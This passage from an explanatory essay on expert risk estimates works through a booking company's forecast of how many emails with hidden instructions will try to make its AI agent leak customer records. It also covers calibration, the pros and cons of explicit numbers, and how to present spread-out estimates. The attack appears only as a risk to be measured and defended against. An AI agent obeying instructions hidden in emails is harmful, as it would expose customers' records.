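$$e^{-12/4} = e^{-3} \approx 5\%$$

If the fraud analyst's figure of 4 is right, the chance of a quiet first quarter is about 37%. A quiet quarter would favour the analyst's figure by about seven to one. The test requires the company to save incoming emails and search them for hidden instructions, and the search will miss well-hidden ones. Several emails from one customer would also count for less than the same number from different people. Even so, the team would have some evidence by April instead of waiting years for a theft.

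In the meantime, the team can practise on questions whose answers will be known within weeks, such as how many support emails will contain a link next month or whether the supplier will replace the agent's model before March. Good results here don't guarantee good estimates of attacks, but an expert whose 80% ranges contain the answer only half the time probably needs wider ranges for attacks too.

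### The argument over explicit numbers

Murray and colleagues publish their uncertain figures because numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. In the pilot, if both groups had written "AI moderately increases the risk", nobody would have noticed that one meant 33% and the other 58%, or traced the gap to a disagreement about hacking exercises. In their methodology paper, they add that a number can turn out to be wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" fits almost any outcome, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise and damage stays flat, somebody has to review the model.

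Critics can reply that people often remember a number after they have forgotten its caveats. The managing director may remember "3%" but not that it came from three people and two further assumptions.

When organisers split a risk into factors, the experts judge the factors but the organisers decide how to combine them. The experts could therefore agree on every factor and still reject the total, and more careful elicitation can't solve this problem. SaferAI's models, for example, hold defences constant, although companies would presumably respond to a wave of attacks. They also treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people.

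A team could avoid this by asking the experts for the total directly, since they may allow for such effects without stating them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this advantage of broader questions in their methodology paper. But broad questions leave each expert free to imagine a different attack, and the answer doesn't show which control would help. The booking company can do both by asking its three experts to estimate the attempts and also the yearly chance of a loss. If the model gives 3% and the experts say 20%, the team should find out what the model leaves out before giving either figure to the managing director.

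The danger of false authority is greatest when a number appears alone, so the page should show how many people gave estimates, how far apart they were and whether the difference affects the decision. For the booking company:

> Three specialists separately estimated how many emails attackers will send in 2027 to steal customer records through our AI agent. Their best guesses were 4, 5 and 12. The $50,000 control pays for itself if we receive more than 5 such emails. We will search incoming mail for them and report the count in April.

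This gives the managing director a reasonable choice that an average of 7 would have hidden. The company could buy the control now, or keep the agent away from customer records until April and decide then.
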